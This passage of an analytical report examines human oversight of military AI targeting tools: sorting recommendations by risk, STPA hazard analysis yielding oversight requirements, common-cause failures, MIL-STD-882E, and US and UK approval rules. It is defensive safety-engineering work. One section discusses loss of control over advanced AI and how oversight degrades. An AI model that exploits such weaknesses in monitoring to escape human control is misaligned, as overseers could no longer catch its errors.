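However, the programme now depends on the sorting. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, that the full check catches 90% of the errors it covers, and that the one-minute look catches 10%. Giving everything the full check would let five errors through. With sorting, the number depends on where the errors land:

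| Errors sorted into the full-check group | Caught by the full check | Caught by the one-minute look | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 36 | 1 | 13 |
| 30 of 50 | 27 | 2 | 21 |
| 10 of 50 | 9 | 4 | 37 |
| None | 0 | 5 | 45 |

The third row shows the result of sorting at random. Whether sorting beats giving every case 4.8 minutes depends on how many errors that hurried check catches. If it caught 40% of the 50 errors, it would miss 30, and sorting would do better only if at least 19 of the 50 reached the full-check group.

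Sorting recommendations by risk is difficult because "high-risk" is ambiguous. It usually refers to how much harm a mistake would do, but a recommendation that doesn't look dangerous can still be likely to be wrong. At Minab, a rule that sent targets near civilians for a full check might have put the school in the low-risk group, because the database listed it as a military site. The school would then have skipped the check meant to find such errors because of the error itself, which is a common-cause failure. Sorting by the software's own confidence has the same flaw if the software can assign high confidence to wrong recommendations.

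Checking a random sample of the low-risk group offers some protection. One extra reviewer can give the full check to 24 of those 800 cases each day. Over five days, the reviewer would expect to find about one error if the sorting works as well as in the table's first row, and about five if it is no better than chance. One bad week proves little because the numbers are so small, but a bad month would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. The sample measures how well the sorting works, but errors in the other 776 cases would still go through.

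### Proceed, narrow or stop

Boardman and McNeish write that real-time supervision may not be feasible when communications fail, the system has to react too quickly, there are more systems than people can supervise, or the information is too complex to follow. More staff can help when there are too many systems, and sometimes when the information is too complex, but not when communications fail or the system has to react too quickly.

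In such cases, control in advance may be the only feasible kind. Commanders can restrict where and when the system operates and what it may do, and specify when it must abort. The commander in the car-bomb scenario did this by marking out the zone in which the guns could fire. But people then have to work out the moral and legal complications beforehand. Before allowing fire at any fast-moving car in the zone, for example, the commander needs good grounds for believing that no ambulance will drive through it.

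A team with ten reviewers and a system that could produce 1,000 recommendations a day can narrow the system's use in several ways. It can cap the list at 240 a day, the number that ten people can check fully. AutoPractices lists limits on the overall speed of decision-making as a possible safeguard. The team could also restrict the system to fixed sites, where a backlog does less harm, or use it to find outdated records rather than to propose strikes.

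Narrowing makes the system less useful militarily, and the team should calculate by how much. CNA's "necessity of autonomy" dimension covers whether the system offers enough advantage over a non-autonomous alternative, including less harm to civilians, to justify its risks. If the two perform similarly, Stumborg and colleagues suggest the user may prefer the non-autonomous one. The comparison should use the pace at which people can oversee the system, which may be far slower than the software. Suppose ten analysts can find and check 150 targets a day without the system. With it, they can fully check 240 of the 1,000 recommendations, so their output is 60% higher rather than nearly seven times as high. That gain may still be worth having, though it might not justify the original budget.

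If no affordable staffing level gives overseers enough time, and no set of limits would make the system acceptable without overseers, the team should stop. Proceeding would mean fielding a system that everyone involved knows has only nominal human approval.

A decision to proceed is valid only while its assumptions hold. Boardman and McNeish describe the lifecycle as continuous and expect forces to reassess human control when the policy or the environment changes, though they admit that doing this quickly during an operation will be difficult. Setting the triggers for reassessment in advance helps. In the example, these could be a daily list above 240, fewer than ten reviewers on duty, or a new type of target.

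### Should a person be the main safeguard?

All of this assumes that a person with enough time is a good safeguard. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro disputes this for fast and lethal situations. He argues that last-minute human override is least reliable where people most want it, because time is short, information is incomplete and mistakes are irreversible, so protection has to come from the design.

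Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They can look at how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour fits local habits. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Either way, somebody has to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing a family. He considers this balance a matter of policy, which officials should settle beforehand and apply consistently.

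Critics object that combat is too varied for training data to cover every situation. Santoro replies that if a situation is strange enough to make a model trained on extensive data fail, an exhausted soldier will probably fail in it too.

The Patriot cases support much of this, since narrower criteria for identifying missiles might have protected the Tornado better than extra training. Boardman and McNeish also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over design more stringent than control during use, because an operator on the loop may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

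Santoro's argument is strongest when operators have "no more information than the system itself possesses", but sometimes they have more. A reviewer who searched for the Minab building in a business directory would have known something that the target database did not contain. During planning, a team should therefore ask whether overseers will have a separate source of information and enough time to consult it. If they won't, Santoro is probably right that their approval adds little.

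Design errors also spread further than individual ones, since a tired soldier may misjudge one van, but a badly chosen threshold causes the system to misclassify every similar van it encounters. Santoro proposes keeping people at the front as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This could work for software that produces hundreds of recommendations a day, if someone soon finds out which were wrong. It works much less well for rare events. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, so a monitor would have had very few cases in which to detect a pattern before the second friendly aircraft was hit.

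Ramos (2026) makes the case for judgement on the spot in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions between his sources, but he opposes letting it make the decision. In close ground combat, he argues, soldiers have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A computer compares the image with patterns it has learned, and enemies disguise themselves to defeat such comparisons. Human judgement may catch things that the system's designers did not foresee.

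His story doesn't prove this, because his judgement failed when every source agreed. It doesn't show that a machine would have done better either, since the machine might have received the same misleading reports. Santoro could reply that the child by the road is just as ambiguous to a frightened 20-year-old. Ramos could answer that the soldier can shout, wait or move to see better, and that a model has these options only if someone thought to include them.

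Santoro and Ramos disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Santoro wants people to set the rules and monitor the system, and Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. That concession should be treated with caution, since Patriot's mistakes in 2003 happened in the sky rather than on a crowded street. Neither gives error rates for soldiers, machines or the two together, which would do more to settle the question than either argument can.

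### Uses that should not be built

Stumborg and colleagues describe groups, such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that seek a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would decide who lives and dies without further human intervention. No improvement in design, testing, staffing or oversight would make such a weapon acceptable to these groups.

CNA's researchers replied in 2021 that they knew of no existing or planned US system that fitted this description. They quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who said that "no sane commander" would use one. This objection to a ban is weaker than it seems, because militaries would give up little by banning something nobody wants. It is also less convincing now, because some loitering munitions reported in Ukraine come close to the description, although a person usually launches them at a chosen target or area.

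Santoro would reply that AI is already part of military operations, so the useful question is how to design it. Supporters of a ban can answer that his argument supports their position, because if people cannot correct a system in time and designers cannot foresee the situations it will be used in, neither safeguard works and the remaining option is not to build it.

The UK opposes creating or using systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". As Boardman and McNeish explain it, the right form of involvement depends on the system and its setting, and some of it can take place before the system is used. The policy could therefore permit a weapon that nobody supervises in the final seconds before it strikes, which many campaigners want to prohibit.

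The planning methods won't settle this dispute. Assaad and Hepworth put ethics outside the scope of their model. CNA's researchers removed concerns that nobody could measure, test or act on, so the objection that a machine should never select a person to kill may not be among the 565 questions. A team that follows either method has to decide separately whether the proposed use of AI is acceptable at all, preferably before it spends money working out how many reviewers it would need.

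## Turning hazards into oversight requirements

By this point, a programme that has decided to proceed has a statement of use and a list of who makes each decision, but neither is precise enough to build from or test against. Safety engineers supply the missing detail by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent. Applied to overseers, this method produces oversight requirements, which are testable statements of what overseers must be able to know, decide or stop, and how fast.

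STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is one method for deriving oversight requirements from hazards, and it rests on the same accident theory as the CAST investigation sketched for Minab. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) recommend starting it before making detailed design decisions. One of their examples shows why checking each part separately isn't enough. A Navy pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one had a poor shot. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live one instead, even though no component had failed.

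### STPA in four steps

Suppose a force wants a tool that searches several databases for fixed military sites and recommends targets to a reviewing officer. The officer can approve a recommendation, put it on hold while somebody checks it, or cancel a strike after approving it. Approval creates a live strike order for a missile unit. This example and all its numbers are invented.

**Step 1: define losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here, the team lists civilian deaths, deaths among friendly forces, and an enemy attack that the force could have prevented.

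A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in worst-case conditions. The distinction separates what designers can control from what they can't. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind but can control the release of radioactive material. Similarly, the tool's designers cannot stop a town from opening a school in a former barracks, but they can prevent these states:

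- **H1:** A strike order is live against a site whose current use nobody has confirmed.
- **H2:** A strike order stays live after new information has cast doubt on the target.
- **H3:** A confirmed threat waits too long for a decision.

Inverting a hazard produces a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that no strike order may be live until somebody has confirmed the site's current use. The team also needs H3, because a tool that never recommended anything would satisfy the other two constraints.

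In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The commander sets the officer's workload, the officer commands the missile unit, and the tool and the analysts inform the officer. For each of the officer's responsibilities, the team works out what the officer has to know and which feedback would provide it.

| Responsibility | What the officer has to know | Feedback needed |
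|---|---|---|
| Approve only confirmed sites | What the building is used for now | Date and source of the last confirmation, with a recent image |
| Hold doubtful sites | Whether the sources disagree | Conflicting records and analysts' notes |
| Cancel when the situation changes | Whether the strike can still be stopped | Time remaining, and confirmation that the unit received the order |

Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. If it shows no line to the officer from the program where analysts write notes, the team has found the gap that hid the 2019 note about the Minab school, and can still close it easily.

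**Step 3: find unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete".

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The officer does not cancel when a report shows families living at the site | H2 |
| Wrongly given | The officer approves a barracks that has become a school | H1 |
| Mistimed | The officer cancels when the missile can no longer be diverted | H2 |
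| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The officer lifts a hold before the analyst has answered, or keeps it on a confirmed missile depot that is about to supply an attack | H1 or H3 |

Each entry has to include the context that makes the command unsafe, because approving a target is often the right decision. That context must be the actual situation rather than what the officer believes. For example, "approves a barracks that has become a school" belongs in this step. "Relies on an old record" is a cause, so it belongs in the next step.

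The team cannot use an existing safeguard as a reason to delete an entry. A second reviewer might notice the problem, but STPA is a worst-case analysis, so the team has to assume that the reviewer could miss it.

**Step 4: find the scenarios.** Some scenarios explain why a person would give an unsafe command. For the approval of the former barracks, the team might write:

- The record is four years old, and the screen does not show its date.
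- One database lists a school, but the tool merges the entries and displays the most common label.
- Forty recommendations are waiting, so the officer reads only the label.
- A second reviewer confirms the site from the same record.

In other scenarios, the right command might have no effect. For example, the officer cancels the strike, but the order goes to a planning system that the missile unit has stopped watching.

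The team can now write requirements that address these scenarios:

| | Oversight requirement | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool offers a site for approval only if an analyst has confirmed its use from images at most **30 days** old. | H1 |
| 2 | Any new note or conflicting record about a site appears on the officer's screen within **60 seconds** and blocks approval until somebody resolves it. | H1, H2 |
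| 3 | The officer has at least **20 minutes** per recommendation, so the tool releases no more than **three** an hour to each officer. | H1 |
| 4 | At least **one** source confirming each site's use does not draw on the target database. | H1 |
| 5 | A cancel order reaches the missile unit within **10 seconds**, and the officer sees confirmation within **15**. | H2 |
| 6 | A recommendation without a decision after **eight hours** expires and alerts the commander. It never becomes an approval. | H1, H3 |

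A tester can check the first requirement by giving the tool a site whose latest image is 31 days old. The tool fails if it offers the site for approval.

Each figure should also have a stated reason. The 20 minutes should come from the timing trials run during planning. The 30 days is a compromise, because a school could open the day after the image is taken, but a one-day limit might require more satellite images than the force can get. The figures also have to work together. Suppose the missile accepts a new order until 60 seconds before impact and the officer needs 30 seconds to decide. Adding 10 seconds for the cancel order and 60 for the analyst's warning to appear gives 160 seconds. A warning filed less than 160 seconds before impact may not save anyone, and the commander should know this before authorising the system's use.

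Some limits remain even if the tool meets all six requirements. The third guarantees an opportunity to check, but a tired officer may not use it. The requirements also apply only to fixed sites. A decision about a mobile launcher preparing to fire could not wait 20 minutes, so extending the tool to launchers would require repeating the analysis.

### When two checks share one source

The fourth requirement guards against common-cause failure, as when reviewers at Minab relied on the same wrong entry. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 case in which two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated that they would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the same battery fault shut down the unit that powered that system.

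Human checks can fail together in the same way. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the chance that an error gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so about 10 of every 1,000 wrong recommendations get through.

If some of the errors come from a wrong record that both checks use, neither check can catch them, so they all get through, even though each check may still miss only 10% of errors overall. If the shared record causes a fraction *s* of the errors and each check misses a fraction *m* of the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* = 0.1. The fraction that gets past both checks is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*².

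| Errors from the shared record, out of 1,000 | Errors each check misses | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 27 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The middle column is the same in every row, so a programme cannot tell which row applies to it by testing the two checks separately. It has to give both checks the same errors and count how many get past both.

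Adding a reviewer who uses the same record barely helps. In the third row, a third such reviewer reduces the errors that get through from 53 to 50. If the three checks were independent, only one error would get through.

Shared sources can be hard to see. If two databases import their entries from a third, all three agree because they repeat one analyst's judgement. Two AI models trained on the same mislabelled images may also make the same mistake. A programme therefore has to trace where each source got its information, and the fourth requirement gives it a reason to do so before it buys the data.

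### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882

A US programme may have to follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), whichever analysis method its staff prefer. The standard defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. It has four severity categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Any mishap that could kill someone is Catastrophic, so the scale does not distinguish one death from the roughly 180 reported at Minab.

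Probability has six levels. An appendix gives example figures, and a matrix converts each combination of severity and probability into a risk level. For a mishap that could kill, the result is:

| Probability | Example figure | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
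| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen | Eliminated |

These figures mean little until the programme states what it is counting. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 leads to a wrongful strike. The probability per recommendation is Remote, which makes the risk Serious. But the tool would cause about 37 wrongful strikes a year, so if the programme counts per year of service, the probability is Frequent and the risk High. The standard lets programmes choose units such as firings, flight hours or years, but requires them to document their numerical definitions. Reviewers should find those definitions before reading the rest of a risk assessment.

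The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The first is to remove the hazard by choosing another design, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety features, adding warnings, and finally using procedures and training. For mishaps in the two most severe categories, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. This counts against any plan whose main protection is telling officers to be careful. In the invented tool, the block on old images is an engineered feature, while an instruction to "check the date" would be a procedure, which ranks last.

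### Software control categories and level of rigour

For software, the standard drops probability from the initial assessment, because finding the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best". The programme instead combines severity with a software control category, which describes how much control the software has and what could stop it. The combination determines the level of rigour, meaning how thoroughly the programme has to analyse and test the software. When an error could kill, the minimum work is:

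| Software control category | The software's role | What the programme must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no assured chance for anyone to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, or shows urgent information, while independent safeguards have time to respond | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone else to complete the command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
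| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to prevent a mishap | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and gives no safety information | Nothing |

The first four categories also require in-depth safety testing. If a programme skips the required work for category 1 or 2 software of this kind, it must record the contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

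Category 3 requires several independent safeguards. A supplier could place the invented tool there because an officer approves every target. But if the officer has 20 seconds and sees only the record that the tool used, there may be no independent safeguard, in which case the tool belongs in category 1. If the programme accepts this nominal approval as a safeguard, the approval fails to catch errors and the supplier no longer has to analyse the code.

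An optional appendix creates a similar problem. It rates a software defect as a Serious risk if one "independent functioning interlock or human action" remains to prevent a severe mishap, and as Medium if two remain. A programme could count two reviewers as two human actions even if both read the same wrong record. Neither review protects against errors in that record, so the risk is High under the appendix's criteria.

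### Which revision applies, and what it says about AI

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023 (GlobalSpec, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) links Change 1 to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. The 2012 text defined a mishap as unintentional death, injury or damage. A programme should state that this definition includes a deliberate strike on a wrongly identified building, because the crew intends the strike but not the deaths of children.

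DeLuca and Vega, who work on system safety at the Pentagon, also report that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group could recommend revising it, cancelling it or adopting a civilian standard. An 882F would follow only if the group recommended a revision and the Pentagon's standards council approved it.

The standard has rules for software in general but none specifically for AI. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards wrote in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (2021) that the Navy's ordnance safety office was looking into guidelines for machine learning. Three years later, a DSIAC webinar on Army aviation, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), still described policies and regulations as "lacking detailed guidance". *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E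 Compliance* (2025) finds that the standard gives little detail on which protections suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

The standard suits learned components badly, even though it doesn't require a failure probability for software. It instead requires analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, which works when engineers have written the rules that the software follows. A neural network learns from examples how to distinguish a barracks from a school, so an inspector can read every line of code without learning how the network will classify an unfamiliar building. The required analyses also leave out training data, where many of the errors begin.

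Testing only partly makes up for this. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million, a team would need about three million trials without an error, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. A model that performs well on desert bases may do much worse in a city, so a single overall error rate can hide poor performance in the cases that matter most.

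A programme can reduce the problem by using ordinary software to set limits around the learned component. The rule that blocks images older than 30 days compares two dates, so engineers can analyse and test it by established methods. They can do the same for the release rate, the expiry rule and the cancel order. These limits preserve the officer's chance to catch a wrong recommendation even when nobody knows how often the model is wrong, though they don't make the model more accurate.

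### Building a safety case alongside the system

In some industries, developers have to present a regulator with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the invented tool, the main claim might be that no strike order is live against an unconfirmed site. Supporting claims would cover the age of images, the independence of sources and the officer's time, each with its own evidence. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes a reusable pattern for linking such an argument to the hazard analysis.

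A team that writes the safety case after building the system may discover a problem that forces it to redesign. *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) describes a phased alternative, in which the team develops the safety case alongside the system, starting with a preliminary version of the case. Most of the evidence is missing at that stage, so the team can use the preliminary version to plan how to get it. If the argument depends on officers catching 90% of wrong recommendations, the team can budget for a trial with real officers. If nobody can describe any evidence that would support a claim, the team should change the design or drop the claim.

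A safety case is only as good as the search for hazards behind it. The team that writes it usually wants its system approved and can easily collect only supporting evidence, so someone outside the team should try to refute the case.

### How much early decisions settle

Engineers often justify this early effort by saying that 70 to 90% of the decisions affecting safety are made during concept development. A timeline in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) places "80% of Safety Decisions" near the start of a project. Fleming and Leveson credit this number to a 1984 report by Frola and Miller. Miller is apparently C. O. Miller, whom Leveson names among the founders of system safety in the United States in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

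The 80% figure therefore comes from a respectable source but has weak support. Fleming and Leveson's slides give no sample of projects, no definition of a safety decision and no method of counting, so the figure is best read as an experienced practitioner's estimate. The 70 to 90% range is centred on the same number and may be a looser version of the same estimate, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

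Even an accurate count of early decisions would not show how many accidents they cause. A project might make 80 of its 100 safety decisions early, but one of the other 20 could still cause its worst accident. At Minab, for instance, the choice to skip a fresh check came shortly before the strike. The estimate is also more than 40 years old, and nobody knows whether it applies to software that developers retrain after delivery.

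*System safety management lessons learned from the US Army acquisition process* describes an audit that came closer to the right method. The Army Safety Center started with accidents and safety restrictions on recently fielded systems and traced the remaining hazards back through acquisition. The audit aimed to find lessons rather than measure what share of hazards began early. Because it started from known problems, it also missed early mistakes that were corrected later. The Minab and Patriot cases are limited as evidence in the same way, since people study them because they went wrong.

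*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) asked 100 respondents how much various problems damage safety work. They agreed most about the harm done by postponing safety decisions. However, inexperienced safety engineers and faulty hazard analyses received the most ratings of "significant negative impact", so starting early may not help much if the engineers lack experience.

The cost of late changes is a better reason to start the analysis early than the 80% figure, although it doesn't support any particular percentage. For example, displaying one more date can mean rebuilding the links between databases. Such costs also help to explain why programmes that find a problem late often settle for a warning or a training course.

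### What STPA can miss

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are leading advocates of the method, and finding more scenarios does not prove that it leads to fewer accidents.

The results depend on the analysts, because the list of contexts cannot be complete even if the four types of unsafe command are. If nobody on the team imagines that a barracks could become a school, the table will have no row for it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) acknowledges that newcomers can get stuck when writing scenarios, and offers a more formal procedure for finding gaps. An earlier tutorial, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024), advises that proficiency takes training and practice with a qualified instructor. A defence programme should also include people who have done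 the overseers' job and somebody who knows how civilians use the places in question.

STPA does not estimate likelihood either. In the invented example, an outdated record and a lost cancel order both lead to requirements, although one might happen every day and the other once in ten years. Teams can rank scenarios by the seriousness of the losses, but that won't help them choose which of these to fix first if both could kill civilians. They need other evidence, such as a sample of the database to learn how many records are out of date. The lack of probabilities helps with learned components, because a team can start without inventing a failure rate that nobody knows.

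**Unforeseen uses** are harder to deal with because the analysis covers only the system as the team described it. If a unit later uses the targeting tool to find vehicles, the 30-day limit on images becomes almost meaningless. An update can also make the analysis outdated, even if the mission stays the same. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Defence* that armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the software and AI models on it may need to change within days or hours. A three-month hazard analysis cannot keep up if the team starts again each time. Because STPA links every requirement to a hazard, the team can instead look up which requirements an update affects and redo only that part, provided the links are current.

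### Applying STPA to loss of control over AI

Researchers have begun to apply the method to the broader concern that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from the idea that control is lost whenever a system leaves the limits that somebody was supposed to enforce. By this definition, a live strike order against a school is already a loss of control, even if the AI did exactly what its developers intended and nobody has noticed a problem.

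They examine each part of a simple control loop: the controller, the process it controls, the means of acting and the sources of feedback. For each part, they provide prompts that connect general causes of failure with characteristics of AI. They demonstrate the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. They also consider how small degradations can accumulate until control is lost, much as reviewers check less and less after a system has performed well for months.

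The prompts could help a defence team that knows the mission well but has little experience of AI. The paper doesn't show that teams using them find more hazards. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only the operating phase and one simple arrangement of controller and process. It leaves out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves and "hybrid human-AI controllers".

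That last omission matters for military decision support, where the officer acts on information that the software has filtered. A team can still apply ordinary STPA by treating the tool's filtering as a separate control action. The tool might fail to show a conflicting record, show it too late or remove it too soon, and each possibility would need a requirement. If several AI agents pass summaries to one another before the officer sees anything, the team has to repeat this analysis for every exchange, and the number of possible exchanges grows quickly. Four agents that can all send summaries to one another have 12 one-way channels, and ten have 90.

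## Putting oversight into contracts, approvals and accountability

An oversight requirement has an effect only if someone is obliged to meet it. The third requirement for the invented targeting tool, for example, gives each officer at least 20 minutes per recommendation, so the tool releases no more than three an hour. This requirement shapes the finished system only if the programme office puts it in its plans, the supplier accepts it in a contract, an approving official asks for proof, and the unit that receives the tool keeps to it. It can drop out at any of these points without anyone deciding to remove it.

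### An invented programme on a real acquisition route

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for where requirements like this one are omitted in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's mandatory route for software-intensive programmes. In the pathway's planning phase, the programme office writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, developers build and release the software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis examined only the planning phase, where written policy becomes documents that a programme has to produce.

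The researchers used a method called Policy Scenario Analysis because following real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal papers. They invented a programme, traced it through the rules and noted at each step whether the rules made clear what the team should do. Their "Targeting AI" combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence into targeting recommendations for a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where communications are unreliable. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. Where the rules worked well for the flight planner but badly for the targeting programme, the AI was probably the reason.

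They chose five situations from ten candidates and checked each against 20 policy documents as they stood in November 2025. Support counted as explicit if a document gave a direct order, a named role, a trigger for a decision or specific content to include. It counted as partial if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and as absent if there was no guidance.

| Concern | Support for the targeting programme | What the rules leave open |
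|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, though the AI guidance sits outside the core rules |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates and support | Partial | When to retrain a model, and when a changed model needs fresh approval |
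| Human oversight | Partial | A review gate or a standard test for passing it |

The Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy call for accountability, limits on use and ways for people to override or disengage a system. But the pathway requires no oversight plan, and no review before the execution phase checks whether the design lets people oversee the system. A programme manager can complete every planning step without recording how much time an operator will have to act. Lugo and Davis call this a "policy-to-artifact gap", where an artifact is any document the programme must produce.

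Ordinary usability and correctness tests are enough for the flight-planning program because a planner who doubts a route can check it against fuel, weight and weather. The operator of Targeting AI, by contrast, has to weigh answers that are only probable and notice when conditions fall outside what the system was built for, and needs real authority to refuse.

Only one of the two researchers did the grading, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. Because the programmes are invented, the study can show what the rules leave to local judgement but can't show how often real programme offices get it wrong. A careful office could already write the 20 minutes into its acquisition strategy. The 20 documents also leave out Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. Including it would have strengthened the policy behind human oversight but probably not supplied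 the missing gate, because the directive's senior review exempts weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected.

The rules have also changed since November 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. A programme should check what this guidance adds before relying on the table.

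Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, in which oversight would be mandatory content. A programme can already add an oversight section to its acquisition strategy, and the official who approves the move to execution can refuse to sign without one. That official could also ask for a minimum human readiness level, a rating of how ready the system is for its users.

### Who signs before development

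**Directive 3000.09** dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, goes through the revised text; he led the group that drafted the original. Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. At the earlier point, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to verify several things:

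- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.
- The weapon can finish an engagement within set limits of time and area, and otherwise stops or asks the operator.
- There is a plan for realistic testing.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

This review is strong on paper because three senior officials must approve the design before the money is spent, but it may rarely have been used. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, also concludes that nobody appears to have used the review.

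Weapons that defend a staffed base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from senior approval. Patriot and Aegis do roughly this in their automatic modes.

According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), US diplomats said in 2016 that the undefined standard of "appropriate" judgment was deliberately vague, because the right level of human judgment changes with the environment. A policy covering every weapon can therefore reasonably omit a single figure, but each programme still needs one in its own requirements. Without it, an official asked to verify "appropriate" judgment for a tool that allows 20 seconds per target would have nothing to measure that judgment against.

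The largest gap is that the 2023 directive does not treat software that recommends targets to people as an autonomous weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

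The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, requires an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone citing the 2023 text needs to check whether a newer edition has replaced it. If the annual reviews lead to new editions, a programme that takes four years to develop could be on its fourth or fifth edition of the directive by the second approval. Its managers should record which edition they used for each decision.

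Congress may put some of this into law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require:

- supervision by human operators
- ways to intervene, stop the system or switch to manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each target selection
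- a central collection of failures and near misses

This list is much closer to what an overseer needs than "appropriate levels of human judgment", although neither gives any times. The Arms Control Association also reports that the House committee's version was less detailed. Both were committee drafts. A programme lawyer should work from the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, and not from the summer's press coverage.

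The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to decision-support tools as well as weapons, and from the start of any development that leads to AI. Each project must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and repeat it when its scope or outputs change materially. The resulting rating determines who must approve the project, and approval can be required from ministers even when the project's cost alone would not require it. Each major defence organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that there is evidence of responsible use.

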